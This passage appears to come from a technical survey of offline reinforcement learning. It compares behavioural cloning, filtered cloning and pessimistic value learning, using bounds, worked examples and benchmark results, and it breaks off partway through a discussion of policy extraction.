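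Imitating the best trajectories uses rewards only to rank them. Like plain cloning, it needs no bootstrapping and cannot overestimate an action. If an offline algorithm fails to beat it, the algorithm's critic has provided no benefit over ranking the trajectories.

Chen and colleagues ran this baseline in 2021 alongside Decision Transformer. They used eight datasets, made up of medium and medium-replay data for the three running robots and for a simple arm that reaches for a target.

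| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cloning all the data | 39.5 |
| Cloning the top 40% | 49.4 |
| Cloning the top 25% | 52.7 |
| Cloning the top 10% | 56.7 |
| CQL | 43.5 |

Decision Transformer came within two points of the 10% filter. Filtering helped most on replay data, where quality varies widely, and raised the HalfCheetah score there from 4 to 41. It barely changed scores on medium data, because a single policy produces trajectories of similar quality. In the delayed-reward tests described earlier, filtered cloning did far better than CQL. It scored between 66 and 103 on the three Hopper datasets, and in the key-and-door task, cloning only the successful episodes worked 70% of the time.

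The filter must leave enough data to learn from. On a 1% sample of the Atari replay data, the top 10% amounts to about 50,000 transitions, and cloning only those scored 2.5 on Pong, compared with 85 for cloning the whole sample. Chen and colleagues do not consider the method realistic, because finding the best percentage requires running the resulting policies.

### Two small datasets

Suppose a robot arm sorts three parcels in a row and earns a reward of 10 for each one it puts in the right bin. The next parcel arrives whether or not the last one was sorted correctly. The dataset has 100 trajectories from each of three operators, and each operator gets a different parcel right and the other two wrong.

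Every trajectory earns 10, so ranking them is useless. At each step a third of the recorded actions are right. A clone that samples actions as often as they occur in the data earns 10 on average. If the two mistaken operators always choose the same wrong bin, a clone that takes the most common action earns 0. Q-learning without discounting compares the actions at each step:

| | Value of the right bin | Value of a wrong bin |
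|---|---|---|
| First parcel | 30 | 20 |
| Second parcel | 20 | 10 |
| Third parcel | 10 | 0 |

The Q-learning policy earns 30, three times as much as any recorded trajectory. A return-conditioned model has the same problem as the filter, because no recorded trajectory earns 30. But if the arm were rewarded only for getting all three parcels right, every recorded reward would be 0, and Q-learning would have nothing to learn from either.

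Value learning has less to gain over imitation when the data is near-expert. Suppose that at a single decision, the expert's usual action succeeds 95% of the time and a slip succeeds 80% of the time. The dataset has 990 examples of the usual action and 10 of the slip. A policy cloned from this data slips 1% of the time, so it succeeds 94.85% of the time.

A value learner without pessimism chooses the action with the better recorded average. There is an 11% chance that all ten slips in the data succeeded, in which case it always slips. Averaged over possible datasets, it succeeds about 93.4% of the time, which is worse than the clone. Subtracting 1/√n from each average, where n is the number of examples, fixes this by lowering the slip's estimate to at most 0.68, while the usual action's is about 0.92. The learner then always takes the usual action and succeeds 95% of the time, only 0.15 percentage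 points more than the clone. A neural critic would also have to avoid overrating actions that are not in the data.

### Bounds for cloning and value learning

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) works out when value learning should outperform behavioral cloning, even if the cloning uses expert data. The analysis assumes a finite number of states, S, N transitions drawn independently, and a total return of at most 1 for any trajectory, as when success gives a single reward of 1. H is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 gives H = 100. C* is the coverage coefficient of the best policy, which is 1 if the data came from that policy.

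The clone copies the recorded frequencies and acts at random in states it has never seen. The value learner subtracts a penalty from each reward, and the penalty shrinks as the state-action pair becomes more common in the data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds on their losses compared with the best policy are:

cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N

pessimistic value learning: √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N

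With 100 states, H = 100 and a million transitions, SH/N is 0.01, and the bounds are:

| C* | Cloning | Pessimistic value learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.001 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 2 | above 1, so no information | 0.16 |

The first term in the cloning bound does not shrink with more data, because a clone of an imperfect policy stays imperfect. On perfect data, cloning has the better bound, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on SH/N by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Real data is rarely perfect in this sense, because people make mistakes and C* also exceeds 1 if the deployed agent starts in different states from the demonstrator.

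Keeping only 10% of the data loosens the cloning bound by dividing N by ten, but it can also tighten the bound by bringing C* closer to 1. If it lowered C* from 1.01 to 1.001 in the example, the bound would fall from 0.51 to 0.15. These bounds are all upper limits on the loss, so a method with a worse bound may still produce the better policy.

Long horizons favour value learning in these bounds because both cloning terms grow linearly with H, while the leading term for value learning grows with √H. Cloning does not distinguish errors that reduce return from errors that don't.

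### Critical states

Few errors matter if the task has few critical states, where only a small number of actions are good. Kumar and colleagues call a state non-critical if a large set of actions has optimal values within ε/H of the best, where ε is a small number, and the other actions are clearly worse. A robot crossing a wide room can take many directions until it has to line up with the doorway, whereas every state on a path along a cliff edge is critical.

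In non-critical states, a clone is still trained to reproduce the expert's exact choices, while a value learner only has to rule out the bad ones. The paper proves that a policy-constrained value learner does at least as well as cloning, up to constants, if no policy spends more than 1/H of its time in critical states, or about one step per effective horizon. The proof also assumes that each state appears in the data as often as the best policy visits it, and that every action appears in every state some minimum number of times. An expert who always makes the same choice in a given state cannot supply such data, so the theorem applies to near-expert data with some variety.

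Variety can come from mistakes. A recording of an expert who never leaves the path contains nothing about how to return to it, whereas noisy data shows what happens after a wrong turn. Kumar and colleagues require that any state-action pair that makes up at least b/H of the best policy's decisions also makes up at least b of the data. The value learner's bound is then

√(H/(bN)) + H/(bN) + √b + C*S/N

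They set b = √H/N and conclude that the loss grows with √H, compared with H for a policy cloned from the same amount of expert data. This result is weaker than it sounds because, with that b, the second term equals √H, or 10 when H = 100, although no policy can lose more than 1. The evidence for noisy data therefore comes mostly from experiments.

### The experimental check

Kumar and colleagues first compared cloning with value learning on 10-by-10 grids with a goal, walls and lava, where the agent moved in the wrong direction 10% of the time. Cloning did best when the data came from the optimal policy. Value learning did much better when the starting states changed, and its lead grew as they mixed in more random data.

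They then compared cloning with CQL on larger tasks, including three in which a simulated arm must open a drawer and grasp an object, sometimes after clearing something out of the way. The clean data came from a scripted expert, and the same amount of noisy data came from a noisier version of the script, including its failures. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
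|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

The gain from noisy data is far larger than the gain from changing the algorithm on expert data. On noisy data, the gap between cloning and CQL also widened from 59 points on the first task, which takes 40 steps, to 71 on the last, which takes 80. This agrees with the theory, but the tasks also differ in ways other than length.

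Untuned CQL beat cloning on only one of 11 expert datasets, which included mazes and a robot hand. After tuning, it scored higher on eight, although some of the differences were within the noise. Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL by looking at its learned values, without running the policies. For example, they added dropout to the critic when the values were extremely negative. Cloning had an advantage because its reported scores came from its best checkpoint.

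Kumar and colleagues also compared CQL with a method that improves the policy only once, using seven Atari games. The one-step method did significantly worse on noisy data, even though they tuned it by testing it in the games. In the earlier comparison by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one step was often better than several on the running robots. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the many chances for stitching in Atari.

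### Human demonstrations

Scripted experts may be easier to learn from than people. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected 200 demonstrations per task from one experienced operator and 300 from six operators of mixed skill. For two easier tasks, they also recorded a reinforcement learning agent at many stages of its training. The only reward was for completing the task. The table gives success rates in percent. Its second column shows a behavior-cloned policy with a recurrent network, which remembers earlier observations.

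| Task and data | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, machine data | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| Move a can, machine data | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Move a can, experienced operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Fit a nut on a rod, experienced operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Fit a nut on a rod, six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
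| Two-arm transfer, six operators | 11.3 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

BCQ beat cloning on the machine data but lost to it on the human data. Part of cloning's lead there comes from giving the policy memory, which helps because a person's next move depends on more than the current observation. But cloning without memory also beat both BCQ and CQL on the human data. CQL's 1.3% success rate on machine data suggests that it was badly tuned for these tasks, and that the human data doesn't fully explain its failures there.

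In a simpler test, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions, throwing the can outside the bin in the failures. A value learner should be able to tell these apart, but BCQ succeeded 45% of the time and CQL 6%, while plain cloning, which also copies the throws, succeeded 64%. The study did not include filtered cloning, which could have discarded all the failures based on their returns.

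Robotics researchers still expect cloning to be hard to beat on such data. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) describes offline reinforcement learning as better suited to large datasets that may be of poor quality than to robot data, where successful demonstrations are easier to select. *MAC-v2* (2026) describes cloning as a strong baseline on mostly successful demonstrations, and its cloning baseline predicts several actions at a time. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) finds that predicting several actions at a time can be essential on human-like data.

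### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In most newer results, whether value learning beats imitation depends on the quality of the data. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), a study of training on data from many robot bodies at once, behavior cloning and implicit Q-learning scored almost the same on expert data, at 63.3 and 63.4 on one dataset and 67.2 and 67.1 on another. On two replay datasets containing many poor trajectories, implicit Q-learning led by 54.6 to 49.7 and by 51.9 to 42.9.

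Value learning seems to beat imitation in driving even though human drivers are mostly competent. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, trained policies on about 200,000 nine-second scenes of recorded traffic and tested them in a simulator on 1,000 new scenes. CQL succeeded in 54.4% of the scenes and collided in 4.1%. The best behavior-cloning policy, which used the same transformer architecture, succeeded in 17.3% and collided in 31.1%. It tended to drift off its path or start circling.

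The reward probably explains much of CQL's advantage over the clones. Guillen-Perez designed it by hand to score progress along the route, time to collision and comfort at every step, which gave CQL information about dangerous situations that the clones lacked. The discount factor was 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the benefit of frequent, informative rewards than for the benefit of value learning over long horizons. Guillen-Perez did not compare CQL with a filtered clone or measure variation between training runs.

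Filtering can also be a first step for a value-based method. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) mixed random, medium and expert data, kept the episodes whose average reward was above the dataset's mean, and trained three existing algorithms on them. A second version ranked episodes by discounted reward. The table gives average returns without filtering and with the discounted-reward version.

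| Robot | BEAR | Implicit Q-learning | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 657 → 7,845 | 7,473 → 10,540 | 8,769 → 10,874 |
| Walker2d | 1,755 → 3,355 | 4,164 → 4,705 | 401 → 3,934 |
| Hopper | 177 → 109 | 2,217 → 2,297 | 2,649 → 2,767 |
| Ant | 3,855 → 2,898 | 4,591 → 4,480 | 1,767 → 1,244 |

The gains for TD3+BC make sense, since its penalty pulls the policy towards the average recorded action, and filtering moves that average towards better behaviour. But filtering also removes the critic's examples of failure, and all three algorithms got worse on Ant. The researchers tried keeping all the data and constraining the policy only on the good episodes, but found the results unsatisfactory. They did not run behaviour cloning on the filtered data, so it is unclear how much the critics added beyond imitation.

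### Choosing a method

The following order of questions is itself a rule of thumb, and the evidence for each step varies.

1. Clone all the data, then clone the top 10%. Both are cheap, and together they set the score that a value-based method has to beat.
2. If almost every trajectory is close to the best achievable and the agent will start in the same kinds of states, stay with cloning. For tables of states, there is a proof that no method can do better in the worst case when the data comes from the best policy itself. Measurements on human demonstrations and expert robot data point the same way. With human data, the clone should have memory or predict several actions at once.
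3. If a good number of trajectories are good from start to finish and the rest are poor, use filtered cloning. The evidence is purely experimental, and the Atari results show that it can fail when little data remains after filtering.
4. If good decisions are scattered across mediocre trajectories, or the data shows mistakes and recoveries, use value learning. BCQ's guarantee for recorded actions proves that this works in a deterministic table, and the drawer experiments measured a large gain with neural networks.
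5. Check how often rewards arrive. Frequent rewards that register mistakes helped CQL in the driving comparison. With one reward at the end of a long task, filtering for success worked much better than CQL on Hopper and in the task with the key. CQL did learn from such rewards in the drawer tasks, which took 40 to 80 steps.
6. Treat a long horizon as a reason to try value learning only if the data covers recoveries or the rewards are frequent. The bounds show that a clone's errors can add up over a long task, but a critic also has to carry values back through all those steps. Weighing the two is a judgement.
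7. Count the trials available for tuning. With none, prefer cloning unless the learned values can guide the tuning, as they did for Kumar and colleagues. Cloning also needs some selection. When Mandlekar and colleagues chose a checkpoint by its validation loss or simply took the last one, its success rate was 10% to 100% lower than the best checkpoint's.

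## What pessimism guarantees and where it fails

Value learning can beat imitation only if actions with little data do not mislead the learner. In simple settings, theorists can prove how much pessimism helps prevent this. They have also constructed problems in which no method works, including pessimism.

### A lucky reward

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) starts from a bandit, a task with a single decision. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while action B gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.25. The dataset contains 1,000 tries of A and one of B, which happened to give 1. A greedy rule picks B because it has the highest recorded average.

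A lower confidence bound subtracts a penalty from each average. For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty is

√(log(2k/δ) / 2n)

where k is the number of actions and n is the number of times the dataset contains this one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true value lies within its penalty of the recorded average. Rashidinejad and colleagues set δ to one divided by the size of the dataset.

| Action | Tries | Average | Penalty | Lower bound |
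|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2.04 | −1.04 |

Choosing the action with the highest lower bound gives A. With one rare action like B, the greedy rule makes the mistake in a quarter of datasets. With 20 such actions, each tried once, at least one has a reward of 1 in 99.7% of datasets. The greedy rule therefore almost always chooses badly, while the lower-bound rule still chooses A.

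The guarantee has a short proof, which *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes as folklore. Suppose every true value differs from the corresponding average by at most its penalty.

1. The chosen action is worth at least its lower bound.
2. That lower bound is at least as high as the best action's, because the rule chose the highest.
3. The best action's lower bound is at most two penalties below its true value.

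The loss is therefore at most twice the best action's penalty, or 0.13 here, however uncertain the other actions are. For the greedy rule, the same reasoning bounds the loss by the best action's penalty plus the chosen action's. That sum is 2.1, which is uninformative because rewards between 0 and 1 already limit the loss to 1.

### Longer tasks

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this to tasks with H decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last decision:

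1. For each state and action, estimate the reward plus the value of the next state.
2. Subtract Γ(s, a), a bound on the error of that estimate, and clip the result to the range of possible returns.
3. Choose the highest-valued action in each state, and use its value as the state's value when estimating the previous decision.

If Γ really does bound all the errors, then

loss ≤ 2 × (sum over the H decisions of the expected Γ(s, a) under the optimal policy)

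If Γ is 0.01 at each of 50 decisions on the optimal policy's path, the loss is at most 1, even if Γ is 10 everywhere else.

The proof splits the loss into errors on the learned policy's path and errors on the optimal policy's path. The first part is a problem for a greedy learner because the same data determines both the errors and the policy, so the policy favors states and actions with overestimated values. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. Subtracting Γ ensures that no estimate exceeds its exact one-step target, so the first part cannot add to the loss. Errors on the optimal path remain, and each is at most 2Γ.

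This is why covering one good policy can be enough. In the earlier two-room example, the unrecorded action 3 does not affect the bound because the best policy never takes it.

Jin and colleagues give a formula for Γ when rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. For a table of states and actions, it reduces to β/√(n + 1), where β is a constant that grows with d and H. If the data covers the optimal path, the loss shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, and no algorithm can have a better worst-case loss by more than factors of d and H. For neural networks, the theorem requires a valid Γ but does not provide one. The spread of an ensemble is a common substitute, but it is not valid when the critics agree on a wrong value.

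### Data close to an expert's

Rashidinejad and colleagues show how the guarantee changes as the data approaches an expert's. Their clearest result concerns tasks with a single decision but at least two possible states. Let C* be the coverage coefficient of the best policy, S the number of states and N the number of samples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the pessimistic rule loses at most

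√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N

and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. With 100 states and a million samples, the bounds are:

| C* | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 (expert data) | 0.0001 |
| 1.01 | 0.0011 |
| 2 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.030 |

On expert data, quadrupling the number of samples cuts the bound to a quarter, the same rate as for behavioural cloning. At larger C*, it only halves the bound. The learner gets the faster rate without knowing that an expert produced the data. This suggests that pessimism is not inherently worse than cloning on perfect data, although the bounds in the previous section gave cloning a clear advantage there. For longer tasks, however, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved the fast rate only when C* is within 1/N of 1, and conjectured that the transition between the two rates is smooth.

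### When greed and optimism do as well

All these guarantees depend on the data covering a good policy. Xiao and colleagues dropped that assumption and studied bandits in which the number of tries of each action is fixed. They compared rules that choose the action with the highest value of

average + α/√n

A negative α gives a lower confidence bound, and α = 0 is the greedy rule. A positive α favours rarely tried actions, as online learners do to explore, although an offline agent learns nothing from trying them. Xiao and colleagues proved that every α in a wide range around zero has almost the same worst-case loss, which depends on how often the least-tried action was tried, and that no algorithm can do much better.

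Each rule has its own worst case. In the example with 1,000 tries of A and one of B, optimism loses 0.25 if B is worth 0.25, but pessimism loses 0.4 if B is worth 0.9. A single try of B is not enough to tell which is true. Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule can stay within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every individual bandit.

The choice between pessimism and optimism depends on which problems one expects. Pessimism works well if the frequently tried actions include a good one. Optimism works well if there is a good action and every action worse than it has been tried many times, which is usually a stricter condition. Suppose the dataset has many tries of a random five out of ten actions and one try of each of the others. The loss bound is then lower for pessimism than for optimism with a probability of at least 99.6%. With two actions, one of them tried many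 times, this minimum probability is only 50%. In simulations, each rule did better on half of the two-action problems, and pessimism did better on almost all problems with many actions.

A hospital's records probably favour pessimism, because physicians mostly choose reasonable treatments. When most of the recorded actions are reasonable, the greedy rule is clearly worse. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that it can lose almost 0.3 even when the best action makes up more than 90% of the data, and that a larger dataset does not rule this out. Xiao and colleagues measured each rule's loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the best action's value. By this measure, pessimism is close to optimal, while the other two rules can be arbitrarily worse.

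### Problems that no algorithm can solve

When there are too many states for a table, a learner has to choose its value estimates from a class of functions, such as those a neural network can represent. Good data and a class that contains the right function are normally enough in supervised learning, but Jiang and Xie stress that they are often insufficient in reinforcement learning. Several lower bounds show why, and they apply to every algorithm, pessimistic or not.

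*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) constructs a problem in which extrapolation error compounds. Every policy's values are linear in d known features, and the data covers all the features equally well but omits one special state at each step. That state's features are a combination of the ordinary states' features, which makes its value √(d/2) times theirs. The ordinary states' values depend in turn on the special state at the next step, so an error in estimating the final rewards grows by a factor of √(d/2) with each step back.

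With 8 features the factor is 2, so an error grows about a millionfold over 20 steps. To compensate, the learner would have to measure the final rewards a million times more precisely, which takes on the order of a trillion samples. In the earlier self-loop example, using only recorded actions in the targets stopped the growth, but no change of algorithm helps here, because the data covers the features without covering all the states and so lacks the necessary information.

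*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) gives the learner much better data. The learner sees the exact reward and transition probabilities for every action in the dataset, and someone who knows the whole family of possible problems chooses which actions to include. The learner can either take a safe reward of 0.5 or choose an action from a continuous range in d dimensions. In one version of the problem, all the other rewards lie in a tiny region of this range, and reaching it is worth more than 0.5. In the other version, the region contains no reward. The two versions look identical outside the region, whose position varies from problem to problem.

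A fixed dataset therefore needs an action in every place where the region might be, which takes tens of billions of actions with γ = 0.99 and 20 dimensions. An online learner needs 21 trials, because the transition probabilities reveal where the region is and it can then try an action there. An offline learner gets the same information but cannot collect more data. The construction relies on a task with no fixed end, and Zanette notes that the problem becomes easy with exact feedback and a fixed number of decisions.

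Offline learning can require a lot of data even when coverage is good. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) assume that the data covers every state-action pair that any policy can reach, with a coefficient of at most 16. They also assume that the value function class has two functions and includes the true values of every policy. Their construction adds data from states that no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations with the reachable ones, and the learner cannot work out where its actions lead. The data required grows at least with the cube root of the number of states. In a second version, which uses only data that policies could have produced, the required data grows with the number of states, or else exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon.

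A common remedy is to also assume Bellman completeness, which means that an exact Bellman update of any function in the class gives another function in the class. Foster and colleagues point out that adding a single function to a class can break this condition, so a larger network is not necessarily safer. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* shows that completeness is not enough either when the data covers only the best policy. In its example, the first choice leads to one of two routes through a large set of intermediate states. Both routes can end in a reward of 1, but the data includes the rewarded final action on only one of them. On the other route, the rewarded action is one of two that are missing from the data.

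The learner in this example can know the possible value functions almost exactly and still not know which first choice leads to the safe route. It can compare the rewards of the two first choices, but these differ by only a small amount Δ, so this takes about 1/Δ² samples. It can also use an intermediate state that appears in both a first-step and a second-step transition, but finding one takes about √S samples. The paper proves that learning becomes feasible if a further condition holds alongside completeness, such as a clear gap between the best and second-best actions. It also gives the first analysis of how much data CQL needs beyond the tabular case.

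These constructed worst cases show that a varied dataset and a network large enough to represent the true values do not guarantee a good policy. They do not imply that learning will fail on a particular robot dataset.

### Too much pessimism

The strength of the penalty matters even in a bandit. Suppose the earlier example has a third action, C, with 100 tries that averaged 0.7, and the penalty is c/√n.

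| Penalty weight c | A (1,000 tries, average 0.5) | B (1 try, reward 1) | C (100 tries, average 0.7) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | B |
| 2 | 0.44 | −1.00 | 0.50 | C |
| 5 | 0.34 | −4.00 | 0.20 | A |

Action C is almost certainly the best choice, and the rule picks it when c is between about 0.33 and 2.9. Above that range, the number of tries matters more than the rewards, so the rule picks the most common action, which amounts to behavioural cloning.

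Choosing the most common action works well on expert data. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the best action makes up 80% of 100 samples, this rule has an expected loss of less than one billionth. If the best action makes up less than half of the data, the same rule can fail completely. They prove that, at least in a bandit, no single setting of the penalty gives the best possible rate in both situations. A penalty weight tuned on expert data may therefore be far too strong for mixed data.

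In longer tasks, a strong penalty can remove all information from the values. Suppose pessimistic value iteration is run with 10 features, 20 decisions and 10,000 trajectories, and each feature occurs 1,000 times at every step. If the unspecified constant in the formula for β is 1, the penalty for a single decision is about 26, but the largest possible return is 20. Every value becomes 0 after clipping, so the values don't distinguish between actions. The theorem still holds, but its bound is uninformative because it exceeds 20. A user has to choose a smaller β to get a useful policy, but the proof doesn't cover that choice.

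### Low values as a starting point for online training

Values that are too low can also cause performance to drop when the agent continues training online. Suppose the offline policy's action is worth 10, but the critic values it at 2. The agent then tries another action worth 5. If the critic learns this value before correcting its estimate of 2, the agent switches to the worse action and its performance drops. Cal-QL, a 2023 variant of CQL, addresses this by not pushing an action's value below that of a reference policy, usually the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy is worth 6 in this state, the penalty cannot push the good action below 6, so the action worth 5 does not overtake it.

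Low values do not explain every such drop. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) trained agents offline on six D4RL tasks, then continued training with ordinary SAC for 200,000 steps. The baselines were Cal-QL (or CQL where the data did not allow it), implicit Q-learning and TD3+BC, and their performance often dropped at the switch, although implicit Q-learning and TD3+BC do not push down the values of unfamiliar actions as CQL does. In two environments, agents quickly lost their skill online even when the dataset was large enough for learning an optimal policy.

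De Lara and Shkurti suggest that a region of poor policies separates the offline and online solutions in the space of network weights. They tested this by averaging each agent's weights from before and after online training in varying proportions. On a simulated kitchen task and a door-opening task, the mixtures performed worse than the original agent for every baseline. On Hopper medium-replay, three of the four methods improved steadily as the mixture shifted toward the online-trained weights, and the same three had shown no drop in performance during online training. This is a correlation on three tasks, and training need not follow a straight line between the two sets of weights.

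SMAC trains the critic so that its values increase towards actions common in successful trajectories. On all six tasks, it moved from offline to online training without a drop in performance. It reduced the total shortfall during online training by 34% to 58% on four of them, compared with the best baseline. Continuing with TD3+BC instead of SAC also avoided the drop but produced worse final policies.

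### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also make an agent look as if it has learned from its rewards when it has not. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained offline agents on benchmark datasets after replacing every reward with zero or reversing its sign. The agents still performed well on many of the datasets. The "survival instinct" is the incentive pessimism creates to stay within the data over the long term. If the data mostly shows good behaviour, an agent that stays within it will behave well whatever the rewards are.

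Suppose a robot should walk forward as fast as possible, and every recorded trajectory moves forward at 0.9 to 1.1 metres per second. An agent that faces a large penalty for leaving the data walks at 1.1 when trained with the correct reward, at some speed in that range with zero reward, and at 0.9 with the reversed reward. If walking at 1.1 scores 100 and standing still scores 0, the agent trained with the reversed reward still scores 82. If the data also included walking backwards at 1 metre per second, that agent would score −91.

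The same effect can appear less obviously in the usual simulated-robot benchmarks. When a Hopper episode ends because the robot falls, that trajectory adds few steps to the dataset, so most recorded steps come from robots that stayed upright. A policy that stays close to the data therefore tends not to fall, which is much of what the task requires.

A high normalised score on a narrow dataset is weak evidence that an algorithm used its rewards well. Beating behavioural cloning isn't conclusive either, because a pessimistic critic can learn to avoid actions that lead out of the data several steps later, even if all rewards are zero. Cloning ignores such consequences. A more direct check is to retrain the same algorithm with zero or reversed rewards and see how far the score falls. If it barely changes, most of the score comes from the dataset and the penalty for leaving it. This check is most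 useful on expert and medium data, where the recorded behaviour varies little. On exploratory data, which shows the robot doing many things unrelated to the task, staying within the data does little to narrow the choice of actions, and a good score is much harder to reach without the right reward.

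## Policy extraction, unfamiliar states and long horizons

An agent can perform badly even if its critic's values never diverge. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, considered three possible causes. The value function may be inaccurate, the policy may make poor use of it, or the policy may act badly in states it encounters only after deployment.

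### Three ways to turn values into a policy

Park and colleagues trained each value function first and each policy afterwards, so the policy could not affect the values. They learned values with SARSA, implicit Q-learning (IQL) or contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a network to tell the states that followed a recorded action from random ones. They then extracted policies in three ways:

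- Weighted cloning is advantage-weighted regression, which copies recorded actions and gives much more weight to the better ones.
- A constrained policy gradient trains the actor to maximise the critic's estimate while staying near the recorded actions, as TD3+BC does.
- With best-of-N sampling, a clone proposes N actions at each step of deployment, and the agent takes the one the critic values most.

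The study covered 16 settings (two value methods on each of eight tasks) and took 15,488 training runs. In each setting, it varied the amount of data for the value function and for the policy separately. If scores rise only when the policy gets more data, the policy is the limiting part. The table gives scores for some of the settings, averaged over all amounts of data. Scales differ between tasks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

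| Task and value method | Weighted cloning | Policy gradient | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker, exploratory data, SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data, IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Large ant maze with varying goals, contrastive | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Large ant maze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Kitchen, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper, IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
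| Robot arm with camera images, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The policy gradient beat or roughly tied weighted cloning in 15 of the 16 settings. The choice of extraction method often mattered more than the choice of value method. On the Walker, replacing IQL with SARSA changed the policy gradient's score by 2 points, while replacing the policy gradient with weighted cloning halved it. The large ant maze was an exception, because SARSA's values gave a score of 0 with every extraction method. The policy gradient and weighted cloning differed most on exploratory data, where the best policy is far from the typical recorded action, and scored similarly on Hopper and in the kitchen.

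### What weighted cloning leaves unused

Weighted cloning can only imitate the recorded actions. Suppose those actions in some state lie between −0.2 and 0.2 and average 0, while the critic's estimate peaks at 0.5 and falls with the squared distance from that point. However strongly the weights favour the better actions, the mean of the cloned policy cannot exceed 0.2. An actor that maximises the estimate minus the average squared distance from the recorded actions chooses 0.25. That action is just outside the data, so it is an improvement only if the critic's estimate is accurate there.

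Weighted cloning also learns from few examples when the weights are sharp. If one recorded action has a weight of e¹⁰ and 999 others each have e², that action carries 75% of the total weight, and the policy effectively trains on fewer than two examples. On the smallest ant-maze dataset, with 100,000 transitions, sharp weights made the policy overfit severely.

The third problem is that every weight is positive, so training raises the probability of bad recorded actions too. If a state had many recorded actions, raising the probability of one would lower the probability of the others, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. In continuous control each state usually occurs once, and a large network can memorise its single action whatever the weight, in which case weighted cloning becomes plain cloning.

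Park and colleagues conclude that one should never use weighted cloning. That goes further than their evidence, since they tuned the strength of each method separately for every amount of data. Weighted cloning was also the safer choice on two expert datasets in the tests by Choi and colleagues described earlier. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025) gives the usual reason for preferring it: the gradient relies on the critic's estimates for actions with little or no data. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) still uses weighted cloning to stay within the range of recorded actions. Its method learns only state values, so it measures an action's advantage as V(s′) − V(s), which also credits the action with any good luck in the transition.

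Some methods combine cloning with guidance from a critic. ANQ, from Mao and colleagues, clones the better actions found by its neighbourhood search instead of the recorded ones, so the policy can move a limited distance beyond the data. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that, with an IQL critic, average success over 30 goal-reaching tasks rose from 48% to 68% when a critic-guided actor was replaced by a cloned policy whose proposals the critic ranks.

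The same study measured how far other actors drift by marking out the region that holds about 95% of a clone's actions and finding the share of actions that fell outside it after further training. The share was 6.8% for a clone, 16.8% for a constrained policy gradient and 31.3% for weighted cloning. The last figure is surprising because weighted cloning trains only on recorded actions. A likely explanation is that the region leaves out rare recorded actions, which weighted cloning makes more common if the critic rates them highly.

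Choosing among proposals works only if the clone proposes a good action. If 1% of its proposals are good, a set of 32 will include a good one only 28% of the time. Raising N makes a good proposal more likely, but it also gives the agent more chances to pick an action whose value is overestimated.

### States the policy meets only after deployment

To test the third possible cause, Park and colleagues trained IQL agents offline on six D4RL tasks (two ant mazes, the kitchen and three robot-hand tasks) and then let them continue online. Throughout, they measured the squared distance between the agent's action and that of a trained expert, which stood in for the optimal policy. They took this average over three sets of states:

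1. states in the training data;
2. held-out states from the same dataset;
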